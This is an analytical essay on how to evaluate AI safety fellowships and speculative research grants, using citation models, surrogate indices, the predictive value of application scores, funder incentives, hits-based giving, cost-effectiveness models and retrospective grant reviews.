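A simple model predicts how much of this to expect from age alone. Suppose a fellow publishes *a* papers a year, and each paper gets *b* citations a year from the day it appears. After *T* years the fellow has *abT*²/2 citations, because the number of papers and their average age both grow with *T*. A cohort half as old should therefore have a quarter as many citations. The last column applies this rule to the sixth cohort's figure. As before, the table combines each main programme with its extension, and the ages are approximate.

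| Cohort | Months since start | Main programme only | Extension | Both | Expected at the sixth's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 41.7 | 45.9 | 43.8 | 47.8 |
| 6 | 24 | 33.0 | 37.8 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| 7 | 16 | 10.3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 11 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.2 | not yet separate | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Age can explain almost all of the decline in mean citations per fellow from the fifth cohort to the eighth. The ninth cohort has more citations than its age predicts, but this means little because its 87 fellows have about 190 citations in total, which a single popular paper could supply. A few highly cited papers can skew a mean, so MATS could usefully also publish medians and the share of fellows above some citation threshold.

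The close fit doesn't prove that the cohorts were equally good. If nobody publishes in the first three months, the eighth cohort's expected figure falls from 7.4 to 5.1, and that cohort then looks better than the sixth. More importantly, the oldest cohort in the tracker began around January 2024, so none of the work its fellows did at MATS can have reached even the three-year minimum by the end of 2026.

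### Preprints, forum posts and a growing field

Alignment researchers often release a paper as a preprint long before a conference or journal publishes it, and the citation window should start with the preprint. If one evaluator starts a two-year window at the preprint and another starts it at journal publication 12 months later, the second will count citations up to three years after the preprint.

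Citations to posts on forums such as LessWrong are harder to count because the main citation databases cover journals and conferences and generally omit forum posts. A post that changed how several teams work could have no recorded citations. If its author later turns it into a paper, the idea's citation record will begin only when the paper appears. An evaluator could search the reference lists of alignment papers for links to forum posts, but this would still miss the influence of posts on other posts.

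Even when citations are counted over a fixed window, growth in the field biases the counts toward newer papers. Suppose the number of alignment papers doubles every year, and each has a reference list of the same length. Two equally influential papers each receive one in every 10,000 references during their first two years, but one appears two years after the other. If the older paper gets 3 citations in its first year and 6 in its second, the newer one gets 12 and 24. The newer paper has four times as many citations, although its share of the field's references is the same.

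Counting all of a paper's citations to date favours older papers, while counting only those from a fixed number of years after publication favours newer ones if the field is growing. The evaluator can correct for growth by dividing a paper's citations in each year by the total number of references in alignment papers published that year. This requires deciding which papers count as alignment, and that choice could noticeably change the results.

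AI-assisted writing could add to this inflation. If AI lets researchers write twice as many papers, with reference lists as long as before, the average paper's citations will double without anyone making more use of it. The same correction would work if the additional papers cite the same mix of work as the others. It would fail if AI tools tend to recommend papers that are already well known, because those papers would gain citations while obscure ones lose them.

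### Learning from human preferences

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described a way to train an AI system by having people compare pairs of its behaviours and rewarding the kind they prefer. The first version appeared in June 2017, when the systems trained this way played video games and controlled simulated robots.

According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the 2017 paper popularised the method that later became the main way to fine-tune large language models before release. A five-year citation window would have closed in June 2022, months before ChatGPT made that use widely known, so an evaluator who followed the standard advice would have missed the period in which the method spread through the industry.

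The paper helped draw other researchers to learning from human feedback well before then, so it was never a Sleeping Beauty. It is closer to the "second acts" that Wang, Song and Barabási say their model can't predict, in which an outside development gives a known idea a new use. Its later citations are harder to interpret because the number of people writing about language models rose at the same time. Many of those citations also simply identify a standard technique and don't show whether the technique made AI safer.

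## Can early signals stand in for later results?

A funder deciding on next year's grant can't wait five years for citations, so it has to rely on what it can measure within months, such as job offers, first papers and mentors' ratings. A **surrogate** is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Cancer trials often use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, because many patients live for years after treatment.

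### When a good predictor misleads

Suppose an evaluator finds that 60% of past fellows who had an alignment job after six months were doing good research three years later, compared with 10% of the rest. A job at six months looks like a good surrogate for later research. The programme then adds interview coaching, which gets more people hired but doesn't make anyone better at research.

| | Without coaching | With coaching |
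|---|---|---|
| Have a job at six months | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Good researchers among them | 24 (60%) | 26 (43%) |
| Good researchers among the rest | 6 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| Good researchers in total | 30 | 30 |

Using the old percentages, the evaluator would predict 40 good researchers among the coached fellows (0.6 × 60 + 0.1 × 40). The true number is still 30, because the 20 extra hires have the same 10% chance of becoming good researchers as people who weren't hired before.

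In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated the condition that rules this out. Once you know a person's surrogate, knowing whether they took part must tell you nothing more about their outcome. If *W* is participation, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the late outcome, then

Pr(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = Pr(*Y* | *S*)

Coaching violates the condition because, among people with a job at six months, 60% of those who weren't coached become good researchers, compared with only 43% of those who were.

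*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains two problems that can break the condition. First, a programme may affect the outcome without going through the surrogate, as when a fellow meets a future co-founder. Second, something unmeasured may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Talented people tend to publish early and also do good research later, so a programme that puts every fellow's name on a mentor's paper will look more useful than it is. In the **surrogate paradox**, the surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse. A fellowship could cause this by rushing people into easy papers instead of letting them learn to tackle harder problems.

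The coaching example is invented, but alumni do credit programmes with more than skills. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 49% said MATS had helped them in hiring rounds by improving their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them "legible career capital", meaning credentials that employers recognise. In the 2025 survey reported in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, alumni most often credited connections and a stronger résumé.

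Such help can have a large effect on hiring. Athey (2026) evaluated two programmes for women in Poland moving into technology jobs, which allocated places at random because they had too many applicants. Mentoring focused on professional networks raised employment in technology by 15 percentage points after twelve months, and a programme for building credible evidence of skill raised it by 11. This may be valuable if employers had been overlooking capable people, but we can't tell from a rise in employment alone whether the new hires do good work.

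### The surrogate index

One measurement rarely captures everything a programme does, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into one prediction of the late outcome. The method needs an older dataset with both early measurements and late outcomes, and a new study that has early measurements for participants and a comparison group but is too recent to have late outcomes.

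1. In the older data, estimate the average late outcome for people with early measurements *s* and background characteristics *x*. This is the **surrogate index**, *μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*].
2. Apply that formula to everyone in the new study, in both groups.
3. Subtract the comparison group's average prediction from the participants' average prediction.

The result equals the programme's true average effect under three assumptions. **Unconfoundedness** means that, after allowing for *X*, the two groups differ only by chance and by the programme, as a lottery ensures. **Surrogacy** is Prentice's condition applied to all the early measurements together. **Comparability** means people with the same *S* and *X* have the same distribution of late outcomes in the older data and the new study. A World Bank blog post gives the example of using Mexican records to predict the long-run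 effect of job training in Guatemala, where comparability would be doubtful.

An evaluator can't test these assumptions with the two datasets, because neither contains both participation and the late outcome. But more measurements can make surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a misleading advertisement that gets many clicks but no extra sales. Measuring time spent on the seller's website would help expose it. Similarly, an evaluator of the coached fellows could add a blind assessment of their research, which would show no improvement.

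### Nine years of employment in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California job-training programme from the late 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial had assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points.

"The Surrogate Index" sets aside the later results from Riverside's job training program to test whether its long-term effect could have been found sooner. It estimates how early employment records relate to nine-year employment among 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, then uses that relationship to predict nine-year employment for Riverside's treatment and control groups.

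| Quarters of data used | Surrogate index | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 36 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true figure. Using the average effect so far as the estimate gave nearly twice the true figure, because the programme's effect faded. Companies often use an early effect to estimate a long-term one, sometimes multiplying it by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls this an "autosurrogate".

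The test was somewhat easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 30% of the effect. But for the remaining 30 quarters, the index still implies an effect of 5.0 points, close to the actual 5.3.

A more serious problem is knowing when to stop collecting data. With three quarters of data, the index gave 4.2 points with a standard error of only 0.4. An evaluator who stopped there would have been confident in a wrong estimate, because the standard error doesn't account for error from failed assumptions. Early employment is also an unusually good surrogate for later employment, while a first alignment job is much more loosely connected to the quality of someone's research.

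### Later tests

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tests the index on nine randomised trials in development economics. The trials tested interventions such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and followed people for 5 to 20 years. Bernard and colleagues hid the late outcomes, estimated the long-term effects from earlier survey rounds, and compared these estimates with the effects measured from the late outcomes.

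The index usually underestimated the true effect. On average it was too low by about 0.05 standard deviations, roughly half the average true effect of 0.105. This happened even though the link between early signals and later results was estimated from each trial's own comparison group, which should make comparability much less of a problem than usual. The index's estimates were more precise, with standard errors about half those from waiting for the real outcomes.

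Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound. This works if the effects it misses point in the same direction as those it captures, but in the coaching example the estimate is too high. The lower bound also holds only on average. The bias varied between cases with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so if it follows a bell curve, nearly three in ten estimates would be too high.

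The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, but estimates of the programme's effect were no less biased when the correlation was high. This makes sense because a measurement can predict the outcome for reasons the programme doesn't influence. For example, a measure of a fellow's talent may predict most of her career even if the fellowship changes only whom she knows.

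*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a more favourable commercial case. After the first month, effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by raw revenue from the first one to six months had no detectable benefit.

### An alignment fellowship, and a link that changes

Suppose a fellowship fills some places by lottery in 2026, admitting 100 applicants and turning down another 100. After six months, the evaluator records who has an alignment job and who has released a paper. Cohorts from 2022 and 2023 show how often people with each combination of these outcomes were doing alignment research after three years.

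| At six months | Won a place | Lost the draw | In the field at three years, older cohorts | If all rates fall | If papers stop being informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and paper | 30 | 10 | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Job only | 20 | 20 | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| Paper only | 20 | 20 | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| Neither | 30 | 50 | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| Effect of a place | | | 14 points | 14 points | 10 points |

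With the older cohorts' rates, the index predicts that 47% of winners and 33% of losers will be in the field after three years, a difference of 14 percentage points. This difference is 20% of the gap between the two rows' rates, because the fellowship in effect moved 20 people in every 100 from the bottom row to the top one.

The older cohorts contain only participants, but the evaluator also needs the rates to hold for rejected applicants. A programme that had tracked its past rejected applicants could check this.

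The link between early signals and later results may also have changed since 2022. If a worse job market lowers every rate by ten points, the two groups' predictions fall equally and the estimate remains correct. But if the gap between rows changes, the index gives a wrong estimate. For example, if AI tools let almost anyone write a passable paper, a paper may no longer indicate who will stay in the field. In the last column, the true effect is 10 points, but an evaluator using the older rates would still report 14.

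A bigger possible change is that, by 2029, AI systems will do most of the work junior researchers do now. Employers might then keep only a few people, chosen for skills that neither signal measures. The true effect on the number of researchers could be zero even if the estimate from the index was still 14 points. Or the few who direct AI systems might accomplish far more, in which case headcount would be the wrong outcome to predict.

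Athey and colleagues derive limits on the error that such changes can cause. In this example, if each rate could have moved by up to ten points in either direction, the true effect would be between 10 and 18 points. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting a standard error alone. The evaluator can also use the older data to predict outcomes at twelve months, then compare the predictions with the actual outcomes in both groups. Inaccurate predictions would be a strong reason to distrust the three-year estimate, though accurate ones wouldn't guarantee that the estimate is right.

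MATS grades a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. These grades had almost no correlation with later publications in any of the three cohorts studied, so they would add little to an index. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between the grades and mentors' ratings falls from 0.23 in the seventh cohort to 0.11 and then 0.06. Each cohort had only 72 to 98 fellows, so chance could easily explain this decline, and MATS also changed the grading criteria.

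### How well do applications predict?

An application score can help predict who will do well, and evaluators can include it among the background characteristics. It isn't a surrogate for a programme's effect, because the programme can't change what someone wrote before it began.

MATS tested whether application features predicted publication. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fellow who published has a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen fellow who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

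| Cohort | Fellows | Published | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.88 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.88 |

These figures are too optimistic, as MATS acknowledges, because it fitted and tested each model on the same people. The 8.0 model appears to use about nine features for only 21 fellows, so even random features would seem to predict publication. The most consistent predictor was an applicant's existing publication record, so the models may mostly show that people who have published will publish again.

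Applications are also weak predictors of mentors' ratings. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. The accompanying text says the share was under 25% in every cohort, but two of these figures are higher. If the analysis used five features for 7.0 and nine for the others, a standard correction for the number of features reduces the figures to about 0%, 23% and 12%.

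A coding test did even worse. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines why the test predicted admission fairly well (an AUC of about 0.77 in the eighth cohort) but barely correlated with mentors' ratings. The same pattern appeared in the cohorts before and after.

The test may still be useful for choosing among applicants. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, most of whom scored well, and a narrow range of scores makes any relationship harder to detect. If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top one in 18 by that score, the correlation among those admitted will be only about 0.2. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* gives the same warning about its combined application score, which had no clear relationship with an outside test taken by 87 applicants who had already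 passed several rounds.

Other programmes have had similar results. A student group at Yale found that its application scores didn't predict how its fellows turned out (*Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive*). The group admitted most applicants in its spring rounds, so a narrow range of scores among fellows is a weaker explanation for those rounds. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied people in the United States who had trained as both doctors and researchers. None of the applicant measures predicted performance in the programme, later research effort or choice of workplace, even when the researchers compared the top and bottom fifths. These studies suggest that funders shouldn't put much weight on small differences between people who have already passed a demanding selection.

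### Ratings by experienced researchers

*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (Lawrence Chan, 2023) presents evidence on first impressions. An anonymous senior researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already wanted to work on AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, then rated them again after looking up what they had done since.

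On a ten-point scale, the average rating changed by only 0.05, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. The first number shows that the researcher was neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall. It says nothing about whether they could tell people apart. For that, suppose the ratings had the same standard deviation, *σ*, at both times. The correlation *r* between them then satisfies

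1.37² = 2*σ*²(1 − *r*)

The correlation was only 0.06 if *σ* was 1, but 0.58 if it was 1.5. Most ratings were between 5 and 8, so either value of *σ* is possible. The two people who now looked best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Even these figures may overstate how good the researcher's early judgment was, because the researcher reconstructed the ratings from memory years later, after some of the 60 had become well known. A single meeting also reveals much less about someone than three months of supervision, so the results shouldn't carry over directly to mentors' ratings.

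MATS mentors rate fellows on research execution, subject skill, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS found that a single factor explains 60–70% of the variation in these ratings. It suspects a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression influences every score, though some fellows may really be strong in all four areas. Either way, an index combining the four ratings would contain much less independent information than it appears to.

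Experts also disagree about proposed research. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model. They initially agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. If their errors were independent, each could have been right at most about 62% of the time. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but agreement was 68% in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the original judge felt strongly confident afterwards. Among pairs chosen for large differences in score, agreement was 77%, and the best AI model matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time.

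These percentages measure agreement and don't show which proposals would have succeeded. They are still a reason to ask reviewers how confident they are and to ignore small differences between scores. Programmes could also ask mentors to record, on a fellow's last day, the probability that she will be doing alignment research in three years. Hindsight couldn't affect these forecasts, and the programme could later check them in the same way as applicants' own predictions about their careers.

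### When funders pay for the signal

A surrogate that works while nobody has a reason to manipulate it may fail once money depends on it. Suppose a funder pays $10,000 for each fellow with an alignment job at six months. With the same staff time, a programme could offer either better research supervision, which would add five placements and five good researchers, or interview coaching, which would add 20 placements and no good researchers. Coaching would earn the programme $200,000 and supervision $50,000.

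This can happen without dishonesty, because programmes that happen to offer coaching will receive more money and grow, and others will copy them. Programmes can also raise their numbers by admitting people who were about to get jobs anyway, steering fellows towards whichever employer hires fastest, or counting short contracts as jobs.

A surrogate index has the same weakness, because its formula comes from cohorts whose programmes weren't funded based on those signals. If a funder publishes the formula, programmes learn which combination of jobs and papers to produce. Adding signals helps only if some are hard to increase without improving the research.

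Individual applicants face similar incentives. MATS offered an optional test of research judgement, which about 394 applicants took. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* lists "Cheated" as one possible result, for people who misused AI tools. As those tools improve, a written test may increasingly measure who uses them well or who is willing to break the rules.

A funder could make manipulation less profitable by holding back part of the payment until fellows have spent two or three years in the field. Paying for the difference in outcomes between fellows and a comparison group would remove the reward for choosing people who would have succeeded anyway. The funder could also keep at least one measurement out of the payment formula, such as a blind review of the research done by a random sample of fellows. If placements rise by half but the reviewed work gets no better,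 the programme is probably increasing placements without producing better researchers.

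## How should research bets be judged before they pay off?

Early signals are most useful when many people go through the same programme and older cohorts show which outcomes those signals predict. A funder who backs one researcher's unusual idea has no older cohorts for comparison and may see no sign of progress for years. The funder then has to decide how much that should count against the project.

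### What silence shows

Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success, and the time successful projects take follows an exponential distribution with a mean of five years. Of 100 such projects, 20 will eventually succeed. Nine of those will do so within three years, which leaves 11 future successes among the 91 projects that have produced nothing. Three years without a success therefore lowers a project's chance of success from 20% to 12%.

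If *p* is the original chance and *m* the average delay, the chance that a project will still succeed after *t* years without a result is

*p*e^(−*t*/*m*) / [*p*e^(−*t*/*m*) + 1 − *p*]

This is the cure model again, with 1 − *p* as the share of projects that never succeed. For a 20% prior, the answer depends heavily on the assumed delay:

| Average delay | After 1 silent year | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
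|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 years | 17% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| 10 years | 18% | 16% | 13% | 8% |

A funder who is fond of a project can keep its estimated chance of success high by lengthening the expected delay as time passes. After ten years without results, the original expected delay of five years gives a 3% chance of success, but a revised delay of 20 years gives 13%. Writing down the expected delay at the start makes this harder to do without noticing.

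The estimate depends on how the delays are distributed as well as on their average. Suppose the researcher has to spend two years building tools before any result is possible, and successes then take another three years on average. The average delay is still five years, but the chance of eventual success after three years without a result is 15%. If every success took exactly five years, the lack of a result at year three would not change the chance.

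### Rare, large successes

Funders of early research often hope that a few grants will produce most of the benefit. Suppose a funder makes 30 grants, each with a 3% chance of being worth 100 units and otherwise worth 1. The expected value is about 4 units per grant, but very few portfolios of this size will show this clearly.

| Large successes among 30 grants | Share of portfolios | Average value per grant |
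|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1.0 |
| One | 37% | 4.3 |
| Two or more | 23% | 7.6 or more |

A funder whose grants are half as likely to succeed as this one's would have no large success 64% of the time. That is only 1.6 times as often as this funder, so a record with no large success is weak evidence that a funder is the worse of the two. An evaluator would need about 1,530 grants from each to reliably distinguish success rates of 3% and 1.5%.

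Delay makes a lack of successes even weaker evidence. If large successes take five years on average to appear, 66% of the better funder's portfolios will have none visible after three years.

The grants may also succeed or fail together. Suppose all 30 rely on the same view of how advanced AI will work, and that view has a 50% chance of being right. If each grant has a 6% chance of a large success when the view is right and none when it is wrong, each grant's overall chance is still 3%, but the portfolio has a 58% chance of producing no large successes.

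A low failure rate isn't a good substitute measure. *High risk high reward philanthropy* reports that the best venture capital funds, which returned five times their investors' money, lost money on a larger share of their investments than less successful funds. Their big wins were more frequent and larger, which made up for the losses.

### Can hits-based giving excuse any record?

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) is the best-known defence of funding projects that will probably fail but could have very large benefits. Holden Karnofsky, then one of two people who approved Open Philanthropy's grants, argued that preventing 500 deaths for certain is no better than a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He said Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. His examples of past successes included the Rockefeller Foundation's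 agricultural research, which led to much larger harvests in poor countries, and Katharine McCormick's support for early work on the contraceptive pill.

Karnofsky expected the best bets to look speculative to outsiders, to lack strong evidence and usually to fail. A careless funder's grants would look much the same, so judging bets this way could excuse any record. He also thought that avoiding conflicts of interest too strictly would rule out some of the best ideas, but being less strict removes another check that outsiders might rely on.

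Famous successes don't answer the objection, because nobody has counted the similar bets that failed. Karnofsky acknowledged possible survivorship bias, but replied that he hadn't picked these philanthropists from a huge number, since they would have been on any short list of the leading donors to their causes. That helps a little, though he still chose the causes knowing how they had turned out. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 for a proper study of the question.

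A funder can write down its reasoning and its odds in advance, then compare those odds with the results. Suppose it gives 100 independent grants a 3% chance of success each. If it waits long enough for any success to appear, the chance of seeing none is only 5%, so an empty record would be strong evidence that the odds were too high. But if successes take five years to appear on average, the chance of an empty record after three years is 26%, even if the 3% estimate were right.

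In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) aimed to publish the main pros and cons of each grant and the premises behind it, but warned that its write-ups often wouldn't persuade outsiders. The current version of the policy, *Hits-Based Giving*, is easier to check. Staff forecast the odds of success and track the forecasts, and they don't fund a project if they are unsure what success would look like. The policy also lists disappointments, such as research on using genetic engineering against malarial mosquitoes, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives.

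Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, tested the accuracy of staff forecasts about grants. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were due for scoring. They had marked 743 of these true or false, leaving 45% unscored. Many of the unscored predictions were waiting for the grant to come up for renewal, so the scored ones may not be typical.

Prieto used the **Brier score**, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, only slightly better than that. Their probabilities were mostly about right on average, but they weren't very good at telling which events would happen. Events they thought at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight scored predictions in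 that group. Events they gave an average chance of 6% happened 12% of the time.

These results provide little evidence about hits. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and only 13% of predictions had a horizon of four or more years. Typical predictions were about whether a grantee would hire staff or open an office in another country. Scoring them shows whether a funder understands its grantees in the near term, but not whether it is right about the importance of their research.

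A forecast also can't be checked unless the data are available when it comes due. In January 2022, GiveWell, a charity evaluator focused mainly on global health, gave a 60% chance that a grant for chlorine dispensers would reach a certain level of cost-effectiveness by April 2023. By then, it didn't have enough new data to update its estimate (GiveWell 2024).

### Counting research years in advance

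An evaluator can model the research a programme should eventually produce instead of waiting for results. The most ambitious public attempt at this in AI safety field-building is *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), written for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and field-building.

Its unit is the **quality-adjusted research year**, or QARY. One QARY is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The model calculates

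QARYs per participant = *E* × *A* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *L*(*t*) *R*(*t*) *P*(*t*) *D*(*t*) *S*(*t*) d*t*

*E* is a weight for the type of researcher and *A* is ability. Inside the integral, *L* is the amount of research the person does, *R* the relevance of their topic, *P* their productivity, *D* a discount for later work, and *S* the chance that they still work in AI. The evaluator does the calculation with and without the programme, multiplies the difference by the number of participants, and divides by the cost.

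In the model's simplest example, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers. It leads each of them to spend 1% of a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of on something irrelevant to safety. That is 0.6 QARYs each and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

The model then adds more realistic assumptions in stages. The table shows the results at each stage, in QARYs per $1 million, for two real programmes: a competition to detect hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, and a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

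| Assumptions included so far | Competition | Conference social |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 1,800 | 34,000 |
| Type of researcher | 690 | 77,000 |
| Ability and relevance of topic | 5,500 | 394,000 |
| Productivity, staying in AI, and discounting | 390 | 29,000 |

By comparison, paying a talented scientist to do relevant research for a year scores 170. The social scores far above the competition mainly because it cost about $15 per participant instead of $300. It also attracted many professors, whom the model counts as ten scientists each, while many of the competitors were engineers, whom it counts as a tenth of a scientist each.

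The last row lowers both scores by a factor of about 14, so it hardly affects the comparison. Most of that reduction comes from treating research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now counts for a sixth as much as one done today. Someone who expects the most useful safety research to require more advanced AI models might want to count later work more heavily instead.

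Relevance has the largest potential effect on the results. One assumption in the model, for instance, is that after the competition, 2% of the research done by participating scientists, professors and PhD students shifts to a topic where a year of work is worth ten years of work on adversarial robustness. Two reasonable views about relevance could produce results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

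Readers on the EA Forum, where the Center published the results, questioned these inputs. One examined the code and found an assumption that the social made attendees' research about 25% more relevant. This reader was surprised by the resulting estimate of half a QARY per attendee. Anyone who stayed for more than five minutes counted as an attendee. If the social changed people's research only a hundredth as much as assumed, its score would be 290, below the competition's. Another reader asked which inputs came from evidence and which from the Center's opinions.

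The Center called most of the model's assumptions first-pass guesses and said that the model should support decisions without determining them. It also recommended that future evaluations compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group, which would replace the weakest guess with data.

The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest because costs, participants and the field have changed. No public model of similar scope seems to have replaced them. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal supports the largest funder's programme with surveys, conversations and general arguments about leverage, and gives no estimate in research years. This avoids false precision but makes it harder for readers to find the exact assumption they disagree with.

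### Looking back at old grants

Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher on forecasting and evaluation, tried to find out what had become of early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small, speculative projects, many of them on AI safety. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) covered 23 grants worth about $800,000, each at least two years old.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of money |
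|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met expectations, and the figure would be 74% if all six grants with unknown outcomes did too. Sempere describes the success rate as 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of money that went to grants that met expectations than to the share of grants that did.

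Sempere relied mostly on quick online searches and at first took a lack of results as a sign of failure. After contacting some grantees, Sempere learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. This makes a lack of visible results weaker evidence of failure. In the earlier example, if an evaluator would notice only half of all successes, three years without visible results lower the chance of success from 20% to 16%, instead of to 12%.

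The ratings also depend on what the fund expected, which isn't always clear. If a grant had a 3% chance of a large success and produced nothing, it did as expected. Some results were also only steps towards the real goal. One grant paid Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment, and their average views then grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant a success, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos led anyone to become a researcher.

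The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. According to EA Funds, its parent organisation, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers wanted to do other work, that more funders now support AI safety, and that some of the most promising grants created legal difficulties for the host organisation. EA Funds calls the fund highly impactful, but the announcement gives no figures to support this and no overall assessment of what the grants achieved.

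About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor has a new name partly because the team closing the old fund thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* also concludes that its evaluation of the old fund can't be relied on for the new one. So by the time bets from 2019 pay off, the people who made them may no longer be giving out money. A public record of each manager's forecasts would keep the lessons useful, because donors could track the manager instead of the fund.

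GiveWell has much better data for evaluating its past grants, since they pay for things such as vaccinations and mosquito nets. Its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) discusses four cases.

| Grant | Expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for childhood vaccination, Nigeria | About 4,000 deaths prevented | About 8,000 |
| Chlorine dispensers for drinking water | About half of people using them | About a sixth |
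| Malaria nets, Democratic Republic of Congo | Child deaths down about 25% | Very close to this |
| Help with supplying amoxicillin, Tanzania | Higher supply | Up from about 50% to 90% |

Even with measurable outcomes, two of the four original estimates were wrong by a factor of two or more. The vaccination programme did better mainly because it cost half as much per child. Part of that saving came from a fall in the value of Nigeria's currency, which GiveWell could claim little credit for predicting. The 8,000 deaths are also an estimate, based on enrolment and an older trial.

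GiveWell discovered the problem with the dispensers only because a separate study happened to cover some of the same areas. The charity's own monitoring had reported much higher use, and independent data collection later indicated that its fieldworkers hadn't always followed the sampling and testing rules. Alignment programmes usually report their own placement rates, so a funder could pay someone else to check a sample.

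The Tanzanian grant is the closest to field-building, because the government already wanted to increase the supply of amoxicillin and might have done so anyway. GiveWell compared amoxicillin with medicines that the grant didn't target. Their supply also rose, but more slowly, which is some evidence that the grant helped. A funder of an alignment topic could similarly compare it with neighbouring topics that received no special support. This would be imperfect, because funders tend to choose topics that are already about to grow.

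### Paying after the result

A **retroactive prize** pays for work once its value is clearer. This helps if good research is easier to recognise in 2031 than to predict in 2026, but the researcher needs money in 2026. With an **impact certificate**, the researcher sells an investor the right to any future prize, much as a new company sells shares. The investor then waits for the prize and takes the risk that the work doesn't win one.

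Suppose a project costs $20,000 and has a 3% chance of winning a $1 million prize in five years. The expected prize is $30,000. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year would pay up to $20,400 for the certificate now, which is enough to fund the project. An investor who wants 15% would pay only $14,900. If the first investor thought there was a 30% chance that the prize funder would close or change its mind, the price would fall to $14,300. The end of the Long-Term Future Fund shows that this risk is realistic, and a funder could reduce it by setting the prize money aside in advance.

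People have tried both ideas. In 2015 Paul Christiano and Katja Grace ran a small experiment in buying certificates for work already done. In 2023 Manifund, an online funding platform, let investors back forecasting projects in the hope of later prizes. Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, has made much larger retroactive payments for software and other work that benefits its users. These trials show that such payments are practical, but they are weak evidence that the payments would work for alignment research. It takes only months to see whether people use a piece of software, whereas a prize for alignment research may have to wait many years and still depend on a judge's opinion.

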